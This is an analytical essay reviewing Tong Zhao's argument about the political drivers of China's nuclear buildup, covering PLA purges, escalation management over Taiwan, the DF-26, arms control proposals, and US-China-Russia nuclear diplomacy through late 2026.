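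Zhao found almost no expert discussion in China of how to win a nuclear war or what winning would mean. He suspects officers are applying Xi's general call for combat readiness to nuclear forces, which it does not suit. Leveringhaus suggests the talk of winning may be meant to keep the PLA motivated through decades of modernization, or to intimidate the United States. Any of these explanations could be true even if China has no worked-out plan for nuclear war. The slogans could still do harm if Chinese planners began to buy weapons to match them, or if American analysts mistook them for doctrine.

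In Zhao's account, Xi's backing also protects the PLA from outside scrutiny and gives officials considerable freedom to decide which nuclear weapons to develop and how to plan for their use. That freedom has limits, however, because the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, has directly commanded the missile force since 1967, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China*. The commission's regulations covered development and deployments as well as operations. Leaders chose strict control of the missiles even when looser control would have given the force a better chance of surviving an attack. Zhao's claim is therefore more convincing for technical choices and contingency plans, which Xi may approve without studying them closely, than for a decision to fire.

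Xi's purges show how insecure the generals are. In 2023 the Rocket Force's commander, Li Yuchao, lost his post along with two of his deputies and a former commander, Zhou Yaning. The campaign was officially against corruption, but Leveringhaus notes that the party uses the word for everything from buying substandard equipment to leaking information and disloyalty. She sees the removals as part of Xi's effort to centralize control. Cheng thinks the continuing purges suggest that Xi lacks confidence in the force's readiness and would hesitate to let commanders launch nuclear weapons on their own authority. According to the CNAS brief, Xi has to rely on military organizations that are often corrupt to carry out whatever options a larger arsenal gives him.

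The purges complicate Zhao's picture of a military that is gaining influence. The PLA has won arguments against civilian experts, but its commanders cannot protect themselves from removal, which suggests that their influence depends on agreeing with Xi. The purges also show that some bad news reaches him. But investigators looking for bribery and disloyalty have no reason to ask whether more missiles will change American policy, and officers who have just seen their superiors purged have good reason not to raise the question.

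### Nuclear threats and escalation management over Taiwan

A possible war over Taiwan gives the PLA a practical reason to think harder about using nuclear weapons. Xi regards unification as part of his historical mission and has told the PLA to be militarily prepared by 2027. Zhao believes officers planning for such a war would now seem negligent if they left out nuclear weapons.

China might threaten to use nuclear weapons. PLA writings that came to light in the mid-2000s describe "lowering the nuclear coercion threshold," which means threatening nuclear use in response to major conventional attacks. Cheng discusses a 2004 military text that lists possible occasions for such a threat, including conventional strikes on nuclear facilities or major cities and threats to the regime's survival. PLA planners seem to have thought that a threat would not violate China's no-first-use policy as long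 as China did not carry it out. One American analyst thinks the text may be a bluff. It appeared eight years before Xi took power, so he did not introduce the idea.

The evidence on what China has learned from the war in Ukraine is mixed. Zhao thinks many Chinese experts believe Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats succeeded in limiting Western military aid, but Cheng cites research that found Chinese writers doubted the threats were credible. Zhao expects China to make bolder threats in a crisis but considers first use fairly unlikely. Cheng also thinks China would abandon its no-first-use pledge only if the regime's survival were at stake. The CNAS brief is more pessimistic, arguing that a war over Taiwan would give Beijing "massive incentives" to reinterpret the pledge or drop it. The difference may be small in practice, since Xi could well see defeat over Taiwan as a threat to the regime.

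Zhao gives more weight to escalation management. Suppose China is winning a conventional war over Taiwan and the United States fires one low-yield nuclear weapon at an isolated military target, such as an airfield on a small island, killing few civilians. China could retaliate against American cities, but it would then lose its own, so Washington might doubt that China would do it. If China did nothing, the American strike would have succeeded. With accurate regional missiles such as the DF-26, which can reach Guam, China could destroy a comparable American military target and try to end the exchange there.

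Chinese strategists noticed this gap in the 1980s but apparently thought war with the United States too unlikely to justify spending much on it. They also believed that a conventional war would almost certainly stay conventional, and that any nuclear exchange would quickly become all-out war. Zhao thinks they now seriously doubt both assumptions. As China's conventional forces overtake America's in the region, Chinese experts fear that Washington will turn to nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. American explanations of a new low-yield submarine warhead have added to the suspicion. The Trump administration justified it in 2018 by pointing to Russia, but in 2022 the Biden administration described it as part of its strategy for deterring China.

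Cheng also finds Chinese writers becoming more confident that China could control a nuclear exchange. The written evidence is thin, because two of the writers are students and others still warn that any use of tactical nuclear weapons would lead to total war. China's DF-26 missiles are better evidence. Cheng cites an estimate that China had about 216 DF-26 launchers in 2024, half of them with a nuclear role, and the Pentagon considers the DF-26 the Chinese missile most likely to receive a low-yield warhead first.

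Escalation management would make it much harder for China to decide how many weapons are enough, because the size of a force meant to answer each possible limited attack depends on the details of American war plans. Washington might also suspect that China was preparing to use nuclear weapons first, and respond by improving its own ability to destroy Chinese missiles. China would then worry more about a disarming strike.

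But Zhao does not think escalation management can explain more than 300 new silos for intercontinental missiles. A proportionate reply to an attack on an isolated target near Taiwan would require a few accurate regional missiles, and missiles built to reach the American mainland would have no direct role. He concludes that the PLA is building some weapons to ensure retaliation, some to manage escalation and others mainly to display power.

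The silos could still have an indirect role by making China's threats of smaller strikes more believable. China could not safely strike Guam if the United States could respond by destroying most of China's long-range missiles, but a large force would survive such an attack. Gerald Brown, another analyst whom Cheng cites, argues that China's nuclear developments are meant to deter foreign intervention and give it more freedom to fight a conventional war in the Taiwan Strait. If he is right, Taiwan explains more of the buildup than Zhao allows, and Xi's hope of changing American attitudes explains less. The timing fits Brown's argument less well, because both Zhao and Zhang trace the main decisions to around 2015–16, when war over Taiwan seemed much less likely.

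## What the argument means for arms control

Washington wants to talk to Beijing about nuclear risks even while the two governments are in dispute over Taiwan, trade and human rights, but Beijing wants to settle those disputes first. Zhao describes this as a conflict between nuclear stability and political stability.

The American approach comes from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on their arsenals while opposing each other almost everywhere else. Many specialists concluded that the worse relations become, the harder governments should try to keep nuclear talks separate. Chinese leaders reject this because they now fear political threats more than nuclear escalation. Mao's generation thought only nuclear weapons could threaten China's existence, since the country's size would wear down any conventional invader. Xi worries more about the party's hold on power, which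 a treaty on warheads would do nothing to protect. Beijing might even expect Washington to spend the savings on other ways of competing with China.

### Doubts about Beijing's approach

Chinese officials ask the United States to respect China's core interests. These once meant sovereignty over Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, but a declaration in 2011 added the political system, social stability and the conditions for economic development. Zhao asks what an American president would have to do to respect them all. Chinese officials have suggested that criticism of human rights abuses and controls on technology exports both violate these interests, without explaining exactly what they want instead. Nor have they said whether they want a binding treaty, or how a president could commit Congress and later presidents to one.

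Washington would also want something in return. American officials fear that if they accepted China's terms, China would push U.S. forces out of Japan and South Korea and settle its territorial disputes by coercion. Beijing says it will never seek hegemony but has offered little beyond such statements. If China won political acceptance by building missiles, North Korea and Russia would have a reason to try the same.

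The Soviet Union had an enormous nuclear arsenal and still did not get what Xi wants. Zhao points out that the weapons helped prevent a direct war with the United States but did not stop the proxy wars, sanctions and political pressure that contributed to the Soviet collapse. The example is less one-sided than he suggests. In 1972, as Moscow was reaching rough nuclear parity, the two countries signed an agreement on the principles of their relationship. A Chinese strategist could conclude that the Soviet Union was recognized as an equal because of its missiles, although relations worsened again before the end of the decade.

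The Chinese reasoning is also somewhat plausible for Taiwan. Chinese strategists see no clear boundary between military and political conflict, so they expect the danger of war to restrain an opponent's political actions. If China raised military tension around the island, Washington might send fewer senior officials there or press the Taiwanese government to avoid provoking Beijing. But China can raise tension with its existing ships and aircraft, and Western specialists disagree about whether a larger nuclear arsenal would make Washington much more cautious. More warheads seem even less likely to persuade Washington to lift export controls, because a threat of nuclear war over computer chips would not be believable.

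### Two standards in American policy

Zhao also accuses Washington of applying one nuclear standard to itself and another to China. The United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first in a war over Taiwan and considers this stabilizing, but regards a Chinese threat of limited first use as destabilizing. For decades it has had forces designed to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, and it would be alarmed if China acquired similar forces. Americans justify the difference by arguing that authoritarian governments are more likely to start unjust wars and make reckless threats, and they can point to Mao, who said more than once that a nuclear war that killed half of humanity might not be a bad thing. But Beijing has no reason to accept a standard that assumes the United States is in the right.

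For a long time, China wanted an American acknowledgment of mutual vulnerability more than any other sign of good faith. Zhao distinguishes between recognizing this vulnerability as a fact and accepting it as a basis for policy. Washington could say that China would be able to retaliate after an American first strike without promising to stop looking for ways to prevent that retaliation. Such a statement might calm Chinese planners, who worry that Americans underestimate China's forces. No administration has made one, partly because presidents do not want to appear to concede something to a rival.

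American aims for damage limitation, which means destroying or intercepting an enemy's nuclear weapons, are also unclear. Some American experts would aim to destroy only part of an enemy's remaining force during a nuclear war, to persuade the enemy to stop. A more ambitious strategy would try to eliminate all of it. Official documents do not specify which strategy the Pentagon is buying weapons for. Because the forces needed for the more ambitious strategy would also suit a disarming first strike, Chinese planners assume the worst. American naval officials add to the suspicion when they talk about threatening Chinese missile submarines, even in peacetime. Zhao cannot tell whether these statements reflect a deliberate policy toward China or a habit left over from hunting Russian submarines.

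Zhao's own evidence suggests that better American statements would have only a limited effect. The Obama administration committed to "strategic stability" with China in 2010, and Chinese concerns hardly changed. Chinese officials have stressed the principle that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Yet when Biden and Xi reaffirmed it in November 2022, only the American account of their meeting mentioned it. Beijing regularly urges Washington to adopt no first use, but many Chinese experts would doubt the pledge if Washington made it. Still, acknowledging vulnerability would do the United States so little military harm that even a modest effect could justify it.

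The political drawbacks of an American statement accepting mutual vulnerability would be greater, because some American allies object. If neither nuclear power dares to use its nuclear weapons, the one with stronger conventional forces may feel freer to fight, a problem called the stability-instability paradox. Japan, which has territorial disputes with China, has consistently opposed any American acceptance of mutual vulnerability. Cronin and Tsujihiro (2026), in *The Trump–Xi Summit’s Nuclear Shadow Over Asia*, wrote that China's nuclear growth was unsettling Asian allies and straining extended deterrence, the American promise to protect them with nuclear weapons. An American statement would not change how many Chinese missiles could reach the United States, but allies could reasonably fear that Beijing would take it as a sign that Washington would risk little for them.

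### How the arms race feeds itself

Zhao expects the buildup to increase the hostility it is supposed to overcome. China adds missiles in secret and expects Washington to become more accommodating. American officials see a rapid, unexplained expansion, and the secrecy helps the most alarming estimates spread. Washington then strengthens its own forces, for example by preparing to move nuclear weapons to Asia or to base conventional missiles near China. Chinese leaders treat these measures as proof of hostility and conclude that they need more weapons.

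In a simpler arms race, each country could give up some of the weapons that frighten the other. Zhao thinks such a trade would be harder with China because American weapons are not the main reason for its buildup. He points out, correctly, that worsening relations alone should not have increased the number of missiles China needed, because its older planning already assumed an all-out American attempt to disarm it. But a missile defense on the scale of Golden Dome would increase that number, so the two countries still have something to bargain over.

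Suspicion also keeps the two countries from settling technical questions. One example is the 2016 dispute over the radar of Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), an American missile defense system in South Korea. Chinese experts, reasoning from the worst case, believed the radar would help the United States defend its own territory against Chinese retaliation. American experts generally dismissed the idea. Specialists from both countries could have calculated together what the radar could detect, but political tensions prevented any substantive exchange, and eight years later they still had not examined the question together. Beijing decided that Washington was denying the threat to hide its real purpose, while Washington decided that Beijing was exaggerating the threat to punish South Korea and weaken its alliance with the United States.

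Zhao presents THAAD as a case of mistrust, but Li and Wu's analysis of decoys gives China's complaint some technical basis. A joint study might therefore have confirmed part of the complaint, which would have been awkward for Washington but would have given the two governments something specific to negotiate.

Mistrust also makes treaties harder to write. Chinese diplomats increasingly insist on legally binding agreements, which usually need Senate approval in the United States. Americans who doubt that China would comply want strict inspections, which Beijing has long considered intrusive.

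### Misreading each other in a crisis

Neither China nor the United States wants an accidental war, which should make preventing one easier, but they disagree about who creates the danger. Chinese experts say it comes entirely from the United States, and cite China's no-first-use pledge. Zhao suspects that many of them have never heard of the PLA's writings on lowering the threshold for nuclear threats.

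In 2020 Beijing feared that the Trump administration might launch a surprise attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to reassure him. Influential Chinese commentators have since argued that China must use its nuclear power to contain American "war impulses," and many in China believe that Washington is especially sensitive to nuclear danger. In another crisis, Beijing might therefore deliberately raise the risk of nuclear war, believing that this would calm the situation. But this contact also supports the American approach, because two senior officers discussed an urgent danger while relations were very bad, without any prior agreement on core interests.

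The DF-26 missile creates a risk of misunderstanding that a phone call might not remove. It can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and crews can reportedly swap them quickly in the field. If the United States detected an incoming DF-26, it might not know which kind it carried and could overreact. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would also have good reason to destroy conventional missiles that threatened its bases. If half the launchers have a nuclear role and American forces cannot tell them apart, an attack that destroyed 20 launchers would probably destroy about ten nuclear ones. China might then conclude that the United States was trying to disarm it.

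Some Chinese experts reply that if the United States is worried about misreading an incoming missile, it should give up launch under attack. They also say that any American strike on Chinese missiles would be a serious escalation, whether the missiles carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Zhao thinks Beijing may even value this ambiguity as a way to protect its conventional force. The point about launch under attack is less persuasive now that China is moving toward the same posture. The ambiguity could make American commanders hesitate, but if it didn't, China would have exposed part of its nuclear force to a conventional war.

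### The recommendations and their chances

Zhao wants Washington to begin with the high-level dialogue about principles that Beijing prefers. He cites as precedents the 1972 Basic Principles agreement, which set out rules for U.S.-Soviet relations, and the Helsinki process later that decade. In the Helsinki process, the Western countries recognized principles of sovereignty that Moscow wanted, and the Soviet bloc accepted language on human rights. He thinks a similar dialogue would show American goodwill and force Beijing to turn vague demands into specific ones.

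This is a sensible way to test whether China's conditions have any content, and talking would commit Washington to very little. But Zhao concedes that the 1972 agreement was more symbolic than substantive, and the Helsinki accords may put Beijing off because dissidents in the Soviet bloc used their human rights provisions against their own governments. China's leaders worry so much about their own survival that they are unlikely to want a similar agreement.

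Zhao also proposes a "strategic security dialogue," a name he chose because Beijing associates "strategic stability" with the Cold War. Washington would agree to discuss no first use, mutual vulnerability or both without promising to change its policy. The two governments could begin with what would make a pledge believable, including which weapons or alert levels would contradict it. In *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, Mount (2024) regards China's old practice of keeping warheads in central storage as evidence that it meant its no-first-use pledge, because the practice put China at a disadvantage by delaying retaliation and making the force easier to destroy. China is losing its best evidence for the pledge as it moves some of its forces to higher readiness, even though it wants others to trust its word.

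Joint technical studies look more practical. American and Chinese experts could use public data to examine whether a missile defense could stop North Korean missiles without seriously weakening China's deterrent. Zhao admits that they might conclude no such defense is possible, but he thinks the work would still moderate Beijing's worst assumptions. Golden Dome has weakened this proposal because it is too large to be explained by the North Korean threat alone. A second study would consider a plan by James Acton and two colleagues for both countries to stop producing nuclear material for weapons and reassure each other that they had stopped. China would have to be more open about civilian reactors and reprocessing plants that could supply plutonium for warheads. Even unofficial studies would need Beijing's approval, and American security rules have made such exchanges harder to organize and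 fund.

Zhao wants China to regularly review its nuclear policy, as the United States does in its Nuclear Posture Review, and publish an unclassified version. The review would address how many weapons strategic counterbalance requires and how to tell whether it is working. These are the right questions, but the proposal conflicts with his own account of Chinese politics. He thinks a change of attitude at the top is unlikely in the near term, so he looks to nuclear experts to make gradual improvements. The leadership has shut these experts out, and they would be in danger if they began a review by questioning Xi's beliefs.

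China could also extend its no-first-use policy by promising never to threaten first use. Other countries would know immediately if an explicit threat broke this promise, whereas they cannot observe an intention to use nuclear weapons. But if Chinese leaders believe that Putin's threats limited Western help to Ukraine, they will not want to give up the option of making similar threats over Taiwan. Taiwan is also an obstacle to Zhao's related proposal that China renounce force in all territorial disputes. China has settled land borders with 12 of its 14 neighbors by negotiation, but it has never ruled out using force against Taiwan.

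Zhao's advice that American officials stop treating remote dangers as likely ones has held up better. He cites General Thomas Bussiere, a former deputy commander of U.S. Strategic Command, who expected China's nuclear capabilities to surpass Russia's "in the next few years." The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) still put China's arsenal at just over 600 warheads and Russia's at more than 5,000.

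### American responses and Zhao's 2026 paper

In a talk at Lawrence Livermore, *Political drivers of China's nuclear buildup*, Zhao (2024) urged American officials to avoid countermeasures that would provoke China and ultimately weaken U.S. deterrence. Nine days later he discussed the report at the Carnegie Endowment event *China's Evolving Nuclear Policy* (2024) with Acton, Cunningham and William Hennigan, who writes about nuclear weapons for the *New York Times*. Acton was not a neutral judge of the advice, because Zhao had recommended that Washington pursue Acton's proposal on nuclear material.

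Later American advice overlaps with Zhao's but does not always have the same purpose. Williams (2026), in *Trilateral “Denuclearization”*, recommended that Washington use talks with China and Russia to prepare for arms control and promote transparency, but also to "out-compete" both governments in nuclear diplomacy. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, came closer to Zhao's top-down method, proposing that the leaders agree on principles first and then direct experts to begin negotiating. Zhang and Zhao disagree about why China is building missiles, so their agreement here suggests that the method does not depend on Zhao's explanation of the buildup.

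Zhao has become more pessimistic about treaties. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, published in September 2026, he sees "little foreseeable prospect" of arms control agreements. He now puts more weight on steps each government can take to align its own policy with its stated aim of preventing nuclear war, including greater transparency, clearer signals and restraint. In 2024 he treated China's increasingly authoritarian system as central to the problem. The later paper concentrates on how Beijing and Washington misread each other, and gives more attention to American allies, outer space and the possible spread of nuclear weapons in the region.

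The newer argument also specifies what each side considers aggressive. Chinese analysts judge a country's policy by whether it uses nuclear weapons against nonnuclear threats and whether it seeks victory in a nuclear war, and they conclude that American policy is aggressive and China's is defensive. American strategists expect China, like any nuclear power, to threaten escalation if it is losing a conventional war. These disagreements give diplomats something more definite to work on than a general quarrel over political legitimacy. The newer advice is also more practical because it requires less of Xi, but it leaves the political causes that Zhao emphasized in 2024 largely unaddressed.

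### Nuclear diplomacy since 2024

On July 17, 2024, the day Carnegie published Zhao's paper, China's foreign ministry illustrated his argument by announcing that it had suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, the previous November. But political disputes did not prevent all agreement on nuclear risk. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although they had not settled their dispute over Taiwan. A year later, in its white paper on arms control, Beijing again said that the countries with the largest arsenals had to make deep cuts first.

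New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*, Washington chose not to renew the treaty because it did not want limits that excluded China. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also blames Russia's war in Ukraine. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, has called for limited nuclear options that could help the United States manage escalation. These developments fit Zhao's warning that China's buildup would lead Washington to strengthen its forces and accept fewer restraints.

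On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen. Their terms beforehand repeated the old confusion. Trump wanted to discuss "denuclearization," while Beijing, as Zhang noted, spoke of "promoting strategic stability in major-power relations." Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Before the meeting, Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had said that clear directives to start expert dialogues would be a significant outcome, and the undated promise falls short of that.

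Zhao would have predicted Xi's preference for broad principles over limits. Xi's participation in talks is more surprising, since Beijing had formally ruled out three-way arms control negotiations when Zhao wrote his report. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) offers a less hopeful explanation, that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to abandon it, to extract concessions. China also has a simpler reason to avoid limits, since its arsenal is, as the Associated Press pointed out, far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

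Zhao's account fits American politics less well. He expected the buildup to harden Washington's overall policy toward China, but by the end of November 2026 Trump had met Xi three times that year, and Xi described relations as "generally stable and improved." A Chinese official could reasonably believe that the larger arsenal had helped, although Trump also wanted trade deals and Chinese cooperation over Iran. Beijing's argument that better political relations would open the way to nuclear talks also has a problem, because China accepted no limits and the United States continued to build Golden Dome.
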